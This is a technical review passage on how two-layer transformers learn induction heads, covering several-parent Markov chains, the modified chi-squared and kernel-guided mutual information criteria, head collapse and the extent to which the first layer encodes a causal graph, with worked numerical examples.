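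In a finite sequence the gradient isn't exactly zero. Up to constants, its size is at most

$$\sqrt c\; \mathbb E\,\|P - \hat P\|^2 + T\sqrt c\, e^{-c},$$

where $c$ is the scale of the attention weights and $\hat P$ the estimate of $P$ from counts. The paper says that the first term decays exponentially in $T$, which looks like a slip, because the expected squared error of an empirical frequency falls only like $1/T$. The conclusion survives. With $c$ proportional to $T$, as in the paper, the bound still goes to zero, like $1/\sqrt T$.

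However, the theorem applies only to particular weights, not to every model that makes these predictions. For example, the reduced model after stage one also predicts little more than token frequencies, but its slope in $\beta$ is 0.18 in the two-token example, so it isn't near a stationary point. The theorem also doesn't establish how long training stays near a stationary point. The paper attributes the eventual escape to curvature in the loss or to noise, but doesn't prove which.

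In its experiment, a two-layer model with two first-layer heads learned chains of order two with five tokens. Both heads attended uniformly at first. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and then one shifted to the token two steps back.

### All heads learn the strongest pattern first

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies this duplication of heads in a model without the second layer. The next token depends on several groups of earlier positions through matrices that are the same for every sequence, so the model doesn't have to infer $\pi$ from the context. Some groups influence the token more strongly than others.

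In a run with three heads and twelve relevant positions, all the heads had moved to the strongest group by step 60. By step 300 one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. When all the attention weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only the first pattern.

Yüksel and colleagues explain this with a regression version of the task. If all heads start identical, at a point that favours the strongest feature, they converge to that feature and each contributes an equal share of it. If they start within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, they stay close for a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, after which a head can diverge from the rest. As this head begins to learn a new feature, it still attends to the old position, which adds an unwanted term to the prediction. The other heads cancel this term by learning its opposite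 until the diverging head's attention has moved.

As the paper points out, stage-wise training would hide this interaction because the cancellation requires attention and value weights to change together. This does not limit Algorithm 1 when there is one parent and one head per layer. The regression theorems also assume that features differ in strength. When the groups in the experiment were equally strong, the model learned one pattern first and the other two together, so the clear sequence of stages depends partly on the data.

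### Which parts of the circuit delay the drop

All these accounts imply that the circuit forms late because its parts depend on each other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) using a method called clamping. Clamping holds chosen activations, from the first training step, at the values they would have in a working circuit while the rest of the network learns.

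The task uses pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains two labeled pictures, then a third picture of the same character as one of the first two. The model must give the third picture's label. The labels are random in every sequence. A two-layer attention-only transformer first learned to divide its prediction between the two labels in the context, which gives 50% accuracy. After a plateau, its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

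Singh and colleagues then kept only one second-layer head, and the model still learned the task with a sudden drop in loss. They clamped different parts of the circuit in this reduced model.

| Clamped from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| the first layer's attention to the previous token | much the same |
| the whole first layer, including what it copies | sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
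| copying of the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| the first layer and the second layer's match | smooth decline, no plateau |
| the first layer and the copying to the output | nearly smooth decline |

They conclude that three parts interact: the first layer, the match in the second layer, and the copying of the retrieved label to the output. Bietti and colleagues train these same three parts in sequence. The experiment shows that supplying some of them removes the plateau, but it doesn't establish the order in which they form.

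A product of three numbers behaves similarly. Suppose a model must learn $abc = 1$ under a squared loss, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1. The rate at which $a$ grows is initially $(1 - abc)\,bc$, or about 0.01. Fixing $c$ at 1 raises this rate to about 0.1, and fixing both $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9. Growth starts slowly and then accelerates when there are two or three factors to learn, but is fastest at the beginning when there is only one.

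The second row of the table is surprising because the first layer in Nichani and colleagues' model only has to learn to attend to the previous token. In an ordinary transformer, the head must also write the copied token into the residual stream in a form that the second layer can separate from everything else there. With concatenation, the model doesn't have to learn this. The reduced model also has a fixed output, so the closest comparison is the run with output copying clamped, which still had a short plateau.

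With more classes of characters, the match took longer to learn, but copying to the output did not. With more possible labels, copying took much longer to learn and the match was unaffected. This second delay could not occur in the reduced model, because its output copies every token correctly before training begins.

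## Tokens that depend on several earlier tokens

Theorem 1 covers positions with at most one parent. In a chain of order $k$, an induction head has to match $k$ tokens at once. Take the sequence A B C A B A C B A B, in which each token depends on the previous two. To predict the next token, the model should use the tokens that followed the earlier occurrences of A B, which are C at position 3 and A at position 6, and ignore the B at position 8, which follows A C. The first layer therefore needs several heads, and gradient descent has to make them attend to different parents.

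### One head for each parent

Each non-root position has exactly $k$ parents, $p(i)_1 < \dots < p(i)_k$, and each combination of $k$ parent tokens has its own row of transition probabilities. The token to be predicted, $s_{T+1}$, also has parents, so the task no longer ends with a random token. Nichani and colleagues give weights that solve this problem and call them Construction 2.

The first layer has $k$ heads. Head $\ell$ copies the $\ell$-th parent of each position into that position. The last position, $T$, is an exception. There, head $\ell$ copies the $\ell$-th parent of $T+1$, because the second layer needs the context of the missing token. A single head in the second layer then compares copies with copies. Its score for position $i$ is

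$$\beta_2 \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \mathbf 1\!\left[s_{p(i)_\ell} = s_{p(T+1)_\ell}\right],$$

which is $\beta_2$ times the number of parents that match. When $\beta_2$ is large, almost all the attention goes to positions where all $k$ parents match, and the output is the frequency of each token at those positions.

In the example, positions 3 and 6 match and hold C and A. Position 10 also matches, because it is compared with itself, and it holds B. The construction therefore gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, whereas the exact count gives one half each to A and C. The extra match matters little when the context contains many real ones.

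The heads must keep the same roles at every position. If head 1 copied the older parent at position 3 and the newer one at position 6, the second layer would compare the wrong tokens. The architecture allows this inconsistency because each head's position–position block has a separate row for every position.

Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers on three graphs. In the first, each token depends on the previous two tokens, and in the second, on the previous three. In the third, the parents of position $i$ are $i-1$ and $(i-1)/2$, rounded down. In all three cases, each first-layer head learned one parent per position, as in the construction. The paper shows this with heat maps but doesn't report a score like the 0.837 for single parents. These runs had to start with small random weights (standard deviation 0.01) instead of the zeros used in the single-parent runs.

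Starting from zero fails because of symmetry. If two heads have the same weights and the second layer treats their outputs alike, swapping the heads changes nothing, so they get the same gradient and remain identical after every step. Two identical heads can't solve the task. For example, if each divides its attention equally between the two parents, then after A B both copies are half A and half B, and the second layer gives the same score to earlier positions that follow A B, B A, A A or B B.

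Random starting weights remove the exact symmetry, but a proof would then have to track tiny differences between heads until they become large, which Nichani and colleagues leave to future work. Even with random weights, Algorithm 1 would be hard to extend because it keeps the second layer so weak during stage one that the heads' effects on the prediction simply add up. The benefit of one head copying a parent then doesn't depend on what the other heads copy, so all the heads could copy the most informative parent.

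### Choosing the parents in a feed-forward layer

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove convergence for several parents, but with a different model. In their data, the parents are at fixed distances, or lags, within a window of the last $M$ tokens. Each sequence has new transition probabilities, and the chain generates the last token. They call a chain of order two a 2-gram, whereas Nichani and colleagues call it a 3-gram.

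The first attention layer uses only relative positions. Head $h$ has one weight for each lag from 1 to $M$ and applies the same weights at every position, so its role can't vary by position. The model adds an empty position $L+1$ at the end of a sequence of length $L$. The heads attend to earlier positions from there as they do from any other position, so the exception in Construction 2 is unnecessary.

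The model concatenates the heads' outputs and passes them to a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. This layer has one trainable weight $c_{\mathcal S}$ for every set $\mathcal S$ of at most $D$ heads. The second attention layer has a single trainable number, $a$. If head $h$ copies exactly the token $h$ steps back, position $l$ receives attention proportional to $e^{a s_l}$, where

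$$s_l = \sum_{\mathcal S} p_{\mathcal S}\; \mathbf 1\!\left[x_{l-h} = x_{L+1-h} \text{ for all } h \in \mathcal S\right], \qquad p_{\mathcal S} = \frac{c_{\mathcal S}^2}{\sum_{\mathcal S'} c_{\mathcal S'}^2} .$$

Each set of lags contributes only if the tokens at all of its lags match. If $p_{\mathcal S}$ is 1 for one set and 0 for the rest, the model is an induction head that matches tokens at exactly the lags in that set.

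This feed-forward layer is unusual because it multiplies entries from different heads together, with one output for every possible product. For a window of ten tokens, an alphabet of ten and sets of up to three heads, it has 124,601 outputs, controlled by only 176 trainable weights.

### The modified χ² criterion

Which set wins? While $a$ is small, $\log c_{\mathcal S}^2$ grows at a rate proportional to $a\,\tilde I_{\chi^2}(\mathcal S)$, apart from a term that is the same for all sets. Chen and colleagues call $\tilde I_{\chi^2}$ the modified χ²-mutual information. Let $Z$ be a combination of tokens at the lags in $\mathcal S$, and $\mu_\pi(Z)$ its long-run frequency. The definition can be written as

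$$\tilde I_{\chi^2}(\mathcal S) = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{Z} \mu_\pi(Z)^2 \left(\sum_{e} \frac{\mu_\pi(e \mid Z)^2}{\mu_\pi(e)} - 1\right)\right].$$

The part in round brackets measures how informative $Z$ is about the next token, $e$. The ordinary χ²-mutual information multiplies it by $\mu_\pi(Z)$, the probability that the current context is $Z$. The second factor of $\mu_\pi(Z)$ is the probability that an earlier position has the same context. It appears because the second layer still attends almost uniformly, so the effect of matching positions on the prediction is proportional to how many there are.

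The criterion therefore rewards informative sets and penalises large ones, because the tokens in a large set rarely all match. The two-token chain with $\lambda = \pm 0.6$ shows both effects.

| Lags in the set | χ²-mutual information | Chance that an earlier position matches | Product, $\tilde I_{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.065 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.122 |

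The true parent, lag 1, has the highest value. Adding lag 2 provides no further information and makes matches rarer. The values are the same for both signs of $\lambda$, whereas $g$, the corresponding quantity in Nichani and colleagues' proof, averages to zero at lag 2. They differ because the second layer now compares two copies made at the same lag, so a negative correlation enters twice and becomes positive.

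Chen and colleagues show that if a token has one parent and all windows are equally common, the criterion finds that parent. The windows don't need to be equally common for an ordinary Markov chain. By the data processing inequality, a token carries at most as much information about the token several steps later as about the next one, and adding lags to a set can only make matches rarer.

### When the criterion leaves out a parent

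With several parents, the penalty can outweigh the information. If all windows are equally common and the alphabet has $d$ tokens, the criterion simplifies to

$$\log \tilde I_{\chi^2}(\mathcal S) = \log I_{\chi^2}(\mathcal S) - |\mathcal S| \log d .$$

Adding a parent to the set helps only if it multiplies the χ²-mutual information by more than $d$. In the usual test data, where every context has an independent random row of transition probabilities, the increase exceeds this threshold by a small margin. In a rough calculation that treats all windows as equally common, $\tilde I_{\chi^2}$ is proportional to $1 - d^{-m}$ for a set of $m$ true parents. With ten tokens, this is 0.9 for one parent, 0.99 for two and 0.999 for three. The full set has the highest value, but its lead is less than 1% if there are three parents, and the training times in the proof are inversely proportional to this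 lead.

For other data, a smaller set of parents has a higher criterion than the full set. Suppose the next token is A with probability 95% after A A, 65% after A B, 35% after B A and 5% after B B, where the older token comes first. To keep the arithmetic simple, these probabilities are the same in every sequence, but small variations would not affect the result. The next token's correlation is 0.825 with the older parent and 0.75 with the newer one. The criterion is 0.34 for the older parent alone, 0.31 for both and 0.28 for the newer parent alone.

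Training would therefore keep only the older parent. After A B, the model would predict A with a probability of about 91% instead of 65%. Its average loss would stay about 0.04 nats above the minimum no matter how long the context was.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may select only some of the parents, or even other informative tokens. They consider this a reasonable compromise because long matches are hard to find in a short context. But $\tilde I_{\chi^2}$ doesn't depend on context length, so the penalty is just as large with a million tokens, where long matches would be plentiful, as with a hundred. The penalty reflects the weakness of the second layer at the start of training more than a shortage of data.

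The paper also gives a remedy for cases where the analyst knows the number of parents, which is to allow only sets of that size. When all windows are equally common, every such set has the same penalty, and the set of true parents scores highest.

### Three stages with very different speeds

In the proof, the model is trained in stages on the population loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $\mathcal S^*$ be the set with the largest $\tilde I_{\chi^2}$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between that value and the second largest.

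| Stage | What is trained | Outcome | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | feed-forward weights $c_{\mathcal S}$ | $p_{\mathcal S^*}$ approaches 1 | error shrinks exponentially, in a time of order $\log L / (a\Delta)$ |
| 2 | first-layer lag weights | each head in $\mathcal S^*$ copies one lag | error shrinks like 1/time, in a time of order $L / (a\Delta)$ |
| 3 | second-layer strength $a$ | $a$ reaches $\frac18\log L$ | fast at first, then logarithmic |

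During the first two stages, $a$ stays at its starting value, which must be at most of order $L^{-3/2}$.

In stage three, $a$ grows faster and faster at first because exact matches are rare. If one position in every $N$ matches, the matching positions together receive a share $e^a/(e^a + N - 1)$ of the attention. This share grows roughly in proportion to $e^a$ until $e^a$ is comparable to $N$, then levels off. For the later period, the theorem gives a growth rate proportional to $1/a$, which would make $a$ grow like the square root of time. But the paper elsewhere describes the growth as logarithmic, which requires a rate that shrinks exponentially in $a$, as in stage two of Algorithm 1. The rate in the theorem is therefore probably a mistake.

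At the end of training, the model differs from an exact induction head on $\mathcal S^*$ by at most a constant times $L^{-1/8}$. This exponent is much better than the $\gamma/24$ in Theorem 1, although the bound is on the distance from exact counting on $\mathcal S^*$ rather than from the lowest possible loss. The guarantee is still weak, because for a million tokens $L^{-1/8}$ is about 0.18, and a matching position has only 5.6 times the weight of a non-matching one.

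### Heads that start with a lag

The proof breaks the symmetry between heads through their starting weights. Head $h$ must begin with its largest weight on lag $h$. Chen and colleagues describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry, but their condition is much stronger than that. If $\sigma$ is the attention that a head initially pays to its own lag, and there are $H$ heads, the condition implies

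$$\sigma^{2H} \ge \frac{1}{1 + \Delta/\big(14\,\tilde I_{\chi^2}(\mathcal S^*)\big)} .$$

The lead $\Delta$ can't exceed $\tilde I_{\chi^2}(\mathcal S^*)$, because the empty set is one of the competitors and has a value of zero. With two or more heads, $\sigma$ must therefore be at least 98%. For the two-token chain with three heads and sets of up to two, it must be at least 99.6%.

The heads copy their assigned lags almost perfectly before training begins, and together they cover every lag in the window. During stage one, the feed-forward weights learn which lags matter. Stage two only removes the last one or two percent of misplaced attention. Cheng and colleagues similarly object that this analysis bypasses the attention mechanism.

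Chen and colleagues' simulations used three tokens, a window of three and parents at lags 1 and 2. They started with a weaker bias, with each head placing 91% of its attention on its own lag. When the model was trained in stages, the feed-forward layer selected lags 1 and 2, the first two heads focused more sharply on their lags, and the third head's attention changed little.

They also trained everything at once, expecting the different speeds to produce the same stages. Lags 2 and 3 dominated at first, which the stage-wise theorem does not predict. The correct pair of parents overtook them later, and the loss dropped sharply. At the end, the correct pair had about 0.6 of the total weight $p_{\mathcal S}$, and two other sets had about 0.2 each.

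### Head collapse

Cheng and colleagues want the attention layer itself to find the parents in any directed acyclic graph. Their model, which doesn't predict tokens, has one attention layer with $K$ heads, one for each parent. They train only the position–position blocks, which all start at zero. The analyst first estimates how strongly the two positions in each pair depend on each other, and gradient ascent then moves attention towards pairs with high estimates.

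The simplest objective of this kind is

$$\frac{1}{KT} \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^{\ell}\, I_f(s_i; s_j),$$

where $w_{ij}^\ell$ is the attention that head $\ell$ pays from $i$ to $j$. It fails because every head gets the most from the same position, the parent with the highest mutual information. Cheng and colleagues call this head collapse. In their experiments, both heads learned the same parent and left the other uncovered, whether the measure was the usual mutual information or the χ² version.

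Different random starting weights would not prevent the heads from copying the same parent, because each head maximises its own separate sum and the objective does not penalise duplicates. A next-token loss can discourage duplication once the second layer is strong enough, because copying the same parent twice then gives a worse prediction than copying both parents.

### A different measure for each head

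The solution in the paper is to give each head its own measure of dependence. Let $\pi^\ell(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that a token is $s'$ when its $\ell$-th parent is $s$, averaged over the other parents. Write $P_i$ and $P_j$ for the distributions of the tokens at $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ for their joint distribution, and $r = P_{ij}(s',s)/(P_i(s')P_j(s))$, all for a given $\pi$. The kernel-guided mutual information for head $\ell$ is

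$$\tilde I_f^{\ell}(s_i; s_j) = \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{P_j(s)\,\pi^\ell(s' \mid s)}{P_{ij}(s',s)}\; P_i(s')\,P_j(s)\, f(r)\right].$$

Without the fraction, this would be the ordinary $f$-mutual information. The fraction gives more weight to token pairs that are likely under $\pi^\ell$. "Kernel" here means the table of transition probabilities $\pi^\ell$.

For $f(x) = x\log x$, a short calculation shows why this works. Let $q_\ell$ be the joint distribution of token $i$ and its $\ell$-th parent. If every token has the stationary distribution and $q_\ell(s',s) = \mu_\pi(s)\,\pi^\ell(s' \mid s)$, then

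$$\tilde I_{\text{KL}}^{\ell}(s_i; s_j) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[ I(s_i; s_{p(i)_\ell}) - D_{\text{KL}}(q_\ell \,\|\, P_{ij}) \Big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $j$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if $j$ and $i$ have the same joint distribution as the $\ell$-th parent of $i$ and $i$ itself. Each head therefore has its highest value at its own parent, unless another position has the same joint distribution with $i$.

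The χ² version is closely related to the first-layer gradient in Nichani and colleagues' proof. Cheng and colleagues use $f(x) = x^2 - x$, which turns the formula into

$$\tilde I_{\chi^2}^{\ell}(s_i; s_j) = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi^\ell(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu_\pi(s_i)}\right] - 1 .$$

This is $g_{ij}$ with $\pi^\ell$ in place of $\pi$. With one parent, the two are identical.

With two parents, however, this version can still collapse. For two equally common tokens, it equals the correlation between $i$ and its $\ell$-th parent multiplied by the correlation between $i$ and $j$. If the parents' correlations are positive, every head's value is highest at the position with the highest correlation with $i$. The earlier two-parent chain, with correlations of 0.825 and 0.75, gives the following values.

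| Head assigned to | Measure | At the older parent | At the newer parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| older parent | χ² | 0.681 | 0.619 |
| newer parent | χ² | 0.619 | 0.563 |
| older parent | KL | 0.396 | 0.389 |
| newer parent | KL | 0.309 | 0.316 |

Both heads select the older parent under the χ² measure, while each selects its own parent under the KL measure, though the differences are small. The χ² measure would also separate the parents if the transition probabilities varied between sequences so that the two parents' correlations had independent random signs, because the products for the wrong parent would average to zero.

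### What the guarantee for general graphs requires

Cheng and colleagues prove that each head concentrates on the position where its measure is highest. This takes at most on the order of $KT^2\log T/(\eta\Delta)$ steps, plus a term that grows as the permitted attention error shrinks. $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in the measure between a head's best and second-best positions. In simulations, the number of steps grew in proportion to $T^2 \log T$ and to $1/\Delta$. The KL measure is the only one for which the paper claims to prove that the best position is the true parent.

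The theorem assumes that the tables $\pi^\ell$ differ from each other and that the analyst can estimate every head's measure to within a quarter of $\Delta$. The second assumption is demanding because the measure for head $\ell$ involves the transition probabilities from a parent that is still unidentified. The paper gives a procedure for estimating the χ² measure, but the KL heat map that shows a correctly recovered graph uses exact values. The theorem and the practical estimate therefore use different measures.

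The paper's argument for the KL result is based on chains, and the extension to general graphs claimed in its appendix doesn't always follow. The calculation above needs the $K$ parents of each position to have the same joint distribution as $K$ consecutive tokens in a chain.

For example, let the first two positions be roots, sampled from the stationary distribution of the two-parent chain, and let positions 3 to 49 each depend on the previous two. Position 50 uses the same transition probabilities, but its parents are positions 2 and 49, which are nearly independent because they are far apart. Position 50 therefore has a correlation of 0.61 with position 2 and 0.33 with position 49. The head assigned to the newer parent still uses the table from the chain, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. Its KL measure is 0.30 at position 2 and 0.20 at position 49, so both heads attend to position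 2.

The guarantee holds for chains of order $K$ if there are no ties. In practice, the method also recovered a ten-node graph that isn't a chain, with two heads and three tokens, using both the exact KL and the estimated χ² measure. Two classical search algorithms recovered the same graph without error, but more slowly.

Some positions may have fewer parents than there are heads. At two such positions in an experiment with two heads, both heads attended to the only parent. At a third, one head attended to the parent and the other spread its attention over unrelated positions.

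In this proof, the label $\ell$ in the objective assigns each head a parent in advance, so the heads can start out identical and still learn to attend to different parents. A next-token loss contains no such labels, so the theorem doesn't explain how the heads in Nichani and colleagues' experiments divided up the parents.

### What a partial match computes

Construction 2 adds up the matches, so at finite strength a position that matches only some of the parents also receives attention. D'Angelo and colleagues work out how this affects the prediction. In their construction, the first layer's $k$ heads copy the tokens one to $k$ steps back. The second layer compares the current token with the copies from one step back, the previous token with the copies from two steps back, and so on. These comparisons line up the contexts without a special case for the last position.

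A position with $m$ matches then has weight $e^{\beta m}$, if all lags have the same strength $\beta$. Write $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$. By the binomial theorem,

$$e^{\beta m} = (1+\gamma)^m = \sum_{M} \gamma^{|M|},$$

where $M$ runs over all subsets of the lags that match. So a position that matches at lags 1 and 2 counts once as a position with no required match, once for lag 1, once for lag 2 and once for the pair, each time with the appropriate power of $\gamma$. Let $K_M$ be the number of positions that match at least the lags in $M$, and $K_M(s')$ the number of those that hold $s'$. The prediction is

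$$f(s') = \frac{\sum_M \gamma^{|M|} K_M(s')}{\sum_M \gamma^{|M|} K_M} .$$

This is a mixture of predictions based on matching zero to $k$ tokens. For the sequence A B C A B A C B A B, eight positions have a full context. Three match the most recent token, three match the older one, and two match both. The next table shows the mixture and the resulting predictions.

| $\beta$ | Weight on no match | On one match | On both | A | B | C |
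|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.459 | 0.195 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.492 | 0.073 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| Exact count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The weights here depend on the counts in the sequence, and a match on the older token alone also contributes. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing instead uses fixed weights and only matches on the most recent tokens. If A B had never occurred before, $K_M$ for the pair would be zero and the prediction would depend only on the shorter matches.

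Whether partial matches are informative depends on the data. If each context has an independent row of transition probabilities, the tokens that followed A C give no information about what follows A B. Partial matches still help on short sequences, because the tokens after many unrelated contexts are spread fairly evenly, so including them is much like adding a constant to every count. The best strength $\beta$ then increases with sequence length. With a vocabulary of five tokens and order two, the paper's approximation for imitating add-one smoothing gives $\beta \approx 2.0$ for sequences of 64 tokens and $\beta \approx 4.4$ for sequences of 1,000. A special token at the start of the sequence can serve the same purpose, since attention to it adds a constant to every count even when $\beta$ is large.

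D'Angelo and colleagues also generated data in which contexts with the same most recent token have similar rows. Partial matches are then evidence, and trained transformers clearly outperformed counting with any of the added constants tested. The hand-built model matched the transformers with only two trainable numbers, the strengths for the two lags. Training made the strength larger for the most recent token, which fits how the data were generated.

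These results describe what the circuit computes but don't explain how gradient descent finds it. The construction assigns a lag to each first-layer head by hand. In the trained models, the heads also divided the work this way, with one copying the previous token and the other copying the token before that, but the paper doesn't prove why the heads learn different lags.

If training ends with all the weight on one set of lags, the model in *Unveiling Induction Heads* no longer uses these partial matches. It combines only exact matches and overall token frequencies. When Chen and colleagues trained all the parameters together, about 40% of the weight stayed on other sets of lags. They regard this run as less ideal than the stage-wise one, but on sequences of only 100 tokens, the remaining weight may be useful smoothing rather than a sign of incomplete training.

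## What it means that the first layer encodes a causal graph

Nichani and colleagues find the causal graph in a single block of the first layer's weights, the position–position block $A^{(1)}$. In their small illustration, position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. After training on such data, row 4 of the block has its largest entry in column 2, and row 5 has its largest entry in column 3. One can read the graph by finding the largest entry in each row.

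The paper calls the trained block the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every edge and a 0 everywhere else, but this is slightly inexact. A gradient step through the softmax doesn't change the sum of each row, so before the softmax, a row that starts at zero always sums to zero, and negative entries offset the parent's large positive one. After the softmax, a row with a parent is close to the matching row of the adjacency matrix, but a root's row has $1/i$ in each of its $i$ places, where the adjacency matrix has only zeros.

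The table omits the edge from the last token to the token to be predicted. This dependence is always present, and the reduced model has it built in because the second layer uses the last token as its query.

The table refers to absolute positions. For a Markov chain, it has a separate entry for every position rather than the general rule "copy the previous token", so a model trained on 20 positions has no row for the 21st. This is easier to see in another of the paper's graphs, where the sequence consists of inputs and outputs of an unknown function, $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$. Each even position has the position before it as its parent, and the odd positions are roots. An extra token at the front would shift every output to an odd position, which the table treats as a root, and every input to an even position, so the model would pair each input with the output before it.

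Concatenation makes the table easy to find because no other information shares its block. In other models, attention can be a poor guide to structure. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compares attention scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back to the inputs that influenced it. Attention scores recovered the causal structure fairly accurately in one-layer transformers but revealed little of it in deep ones. Relevance propagation showed that the deep models still contained the structure, and with this method deeper models did better than shallow ones on nonlinear, long-range data.

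### What the weights do not contain

The model estimates the transition matrix $\pi$ from each context rather than storing it in the trained weights. It counts transitions as it would for a Markov chain, but along the edges of the stored graph.

In the function example, the pairing of inputs with outputs is the same in all sequences and goes into the weights, whereas $f$ changes and has to come from the context. (Theorem 1 covers this graph, but not a deterministic $f$, because it requires every transition probability to be positive.)

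### In what sense the graph is causal

In causal inference, an arrow from X to Y means that setting X to a different value would change the distribution of Y. The task fits this definition because a program generates each token from its parent, so overwriting a token during generation would affect its descendants. But the training data contain no such interventions, so gradient descent can use only the statistical dependence between tokens. Nichani and colleagues also don't test whether the trained model can predict the effect of an intervention.

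Dependence alone usually can't determine a causal graph. A two-token chain that repeats 80% of the time has the same statistics when read backwards, so the frequencies don't show which token generated which. Nichani and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all edges run forwards in the sequence. The causal mask stops the model from attending to later positions, so it never has to learn the direction of an edge.

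When a token has several parents, the order of the tokens and the mutual information between pairs of them may not be enough to identify the parents. Suppose a token is A if the two tokens before it are equal and B if they differ, with exceptions 20% of the time. Neither parent alone gives any information about the token, but the token three steps back, which is not a parent, agrees with it 68% of the time. Choosing the position with the highest mutual information would therefore pick a token that isn't a parent. The data processing inequality rules out this error when each token has a single parent and there are no hidden variables. Chen and colleagues derive a criterion that scores sets of positions, and its value is higher for the two parents together (0.09) than for the token three steps back (0.065).

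A hidden common cause can mislead even when each token appears to have one parent. The theorems assume that every cause is in the sequence, so the following example goes beyond them. Suppose each odd position records a barometer reading and the next position records the weather that followed. A stands for low pressure or a storm, and B for high pressure or fair weather. In one version of the data, the reading determines the chance of a storm through $\pi$. In the other, the true air pressure, which is not in the sequence, determines that chance through $\pi$, and the barometer copies the pressure exactly.

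Each sequence has the same probability in both versions, so the population loss, its gradients and the trained weights are also the same. In both, the table gives the barometer reading as the parent of the weather. Yet in the second version, moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. No learning method could distinguish the two versions from these sequences alone. The uniformly random last token doesn't help, because it could be a copy of a random air pressure.

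With an unreliable barometer, the gradient and the oracle algorithm can produce different graphs. Suppose the reading and the weather both come from $\pi$ given the hidden pressure, with $\lambda = 0.6$ in half the sequences and $-0.6$ in the other half, and the token to be predicted still depends directly on the last token. The reading and the weather then agree 68% of the time whatever the sign of $\lambda$, so the oracle algorithm would link them. But the first layer's gradient depends on $g$, which here is $\lambda^3$ and averages to zero, so the weather would stay a root. The first layer therefore stores which earlier token is related to each token in the way that the last token is related to the next one, which is more specific than storing which tokens are dependent.

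Transformers can also learn to reason about a cause they don't observe. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports on 45 two-layer models with 4,051 parameters each. In their data, one variable is the parent of two others, and its token may come after both of its children. In one context, whenever the parent came last, the loss excluded it and the models could not attend to it. The successfully trained models still reproduced the dependencies that the true graph implies. This is a stronger test than predicting visible tokens from visible parents, but it still tests for dependencies, which different graphs can share.

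### When the graph changes between sequences

A fixed table of parents is no use if the graph differs from one sequence to the next. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo and colleagues study this reversed case, where the model can store the fixed transition matrix $P^*$ but has to infer the lag $k$ between a token and its parent from the context. A model could in principle treat the data as a chain of order $\hat k$, the largest possible lag, and count whole combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of five tokens and $\hat k = 3$, it would have to estimate 625 combinations from 128 tokens.

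The paper constructs a three-layer disentangled transformer that scores the candidate lags instead. The first layer's attention weights, which follow the transition probabilities, serve as the scores. For lag $k$ in the candidate set $\mathcal K$, the score at position $i$ is

$$\tilde p_{i,k} = \frac{P^*(s_i \mid s_{i-k})}{\sum_{l \in \mathcal K} P^*(s_i \mid s_{i-l})} .$$

For example, suppose tokens repeat their parent 80% of the time, the possible lags are 1 and 2, and the sequence is A B A B A A B.

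| Position | Token | One step back | Two steps back | Score for lag 1 | Score for lag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | A | B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | A | B | A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | A | A | B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 7 | B | A | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Each position's vector includes a one-hot encoding of that position, so when the first layer copies a weighted sum of these vectors, it also records the attention weights. For example, if position 6 attends to position 5 with weight 0.8 and to position 4 with weight 0.2, the copied vector has 0.8 in the slot for position 5 and 0.2 in the slot for position 4.

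The second layer has to average the scores without mixing up the lags. With two lags, positions 5 and 6 both use the slot for position 4, position 5 for lag 1 and position 6 for lag 2. The construction therefore uses two heads. At position 7, one head averages positions 3, 5 and 7, and the other averages positions 4 and 6, so no slot receives two different scores. In general, the construction uses $K$ heads for $K$ consecutive lags, and each head attends to every $K$-th position. A single head also works, but it uses only about one position in $K$.

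The third layer is the selective induction head. In a long sequence, its score for the position $k-1$ steps before the last is the average score of lag $k$ multiplied by a constant $\beta$. If $\beta$ is large, nearly all the attention goes to the position that corresponds to the best lag. In the example this is position 6, which holds an A, whereas lag 1 would correspond to position 7, which holds a B. The output matrix, which contains $P^*$, then predicts another A with 80% probability.

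An ideal predictor would not commit to one lag so early. The sequence is 16 times as probable under lag 2 as under lag 1, so lag 2 has a probability of 94% and the next token is A with probability 76%. On long sequences the difference disappears if the correct lag has the highest average score. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that no other lag has a higher expected score in two cases, when there are only two lags and when the tokens at the candidate lags are independent. For the general case they rely on simulations with 1,000 random transition matrices and 12 possible lags, in which the correct lag always scored highest.

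### What trained models do with varying lags

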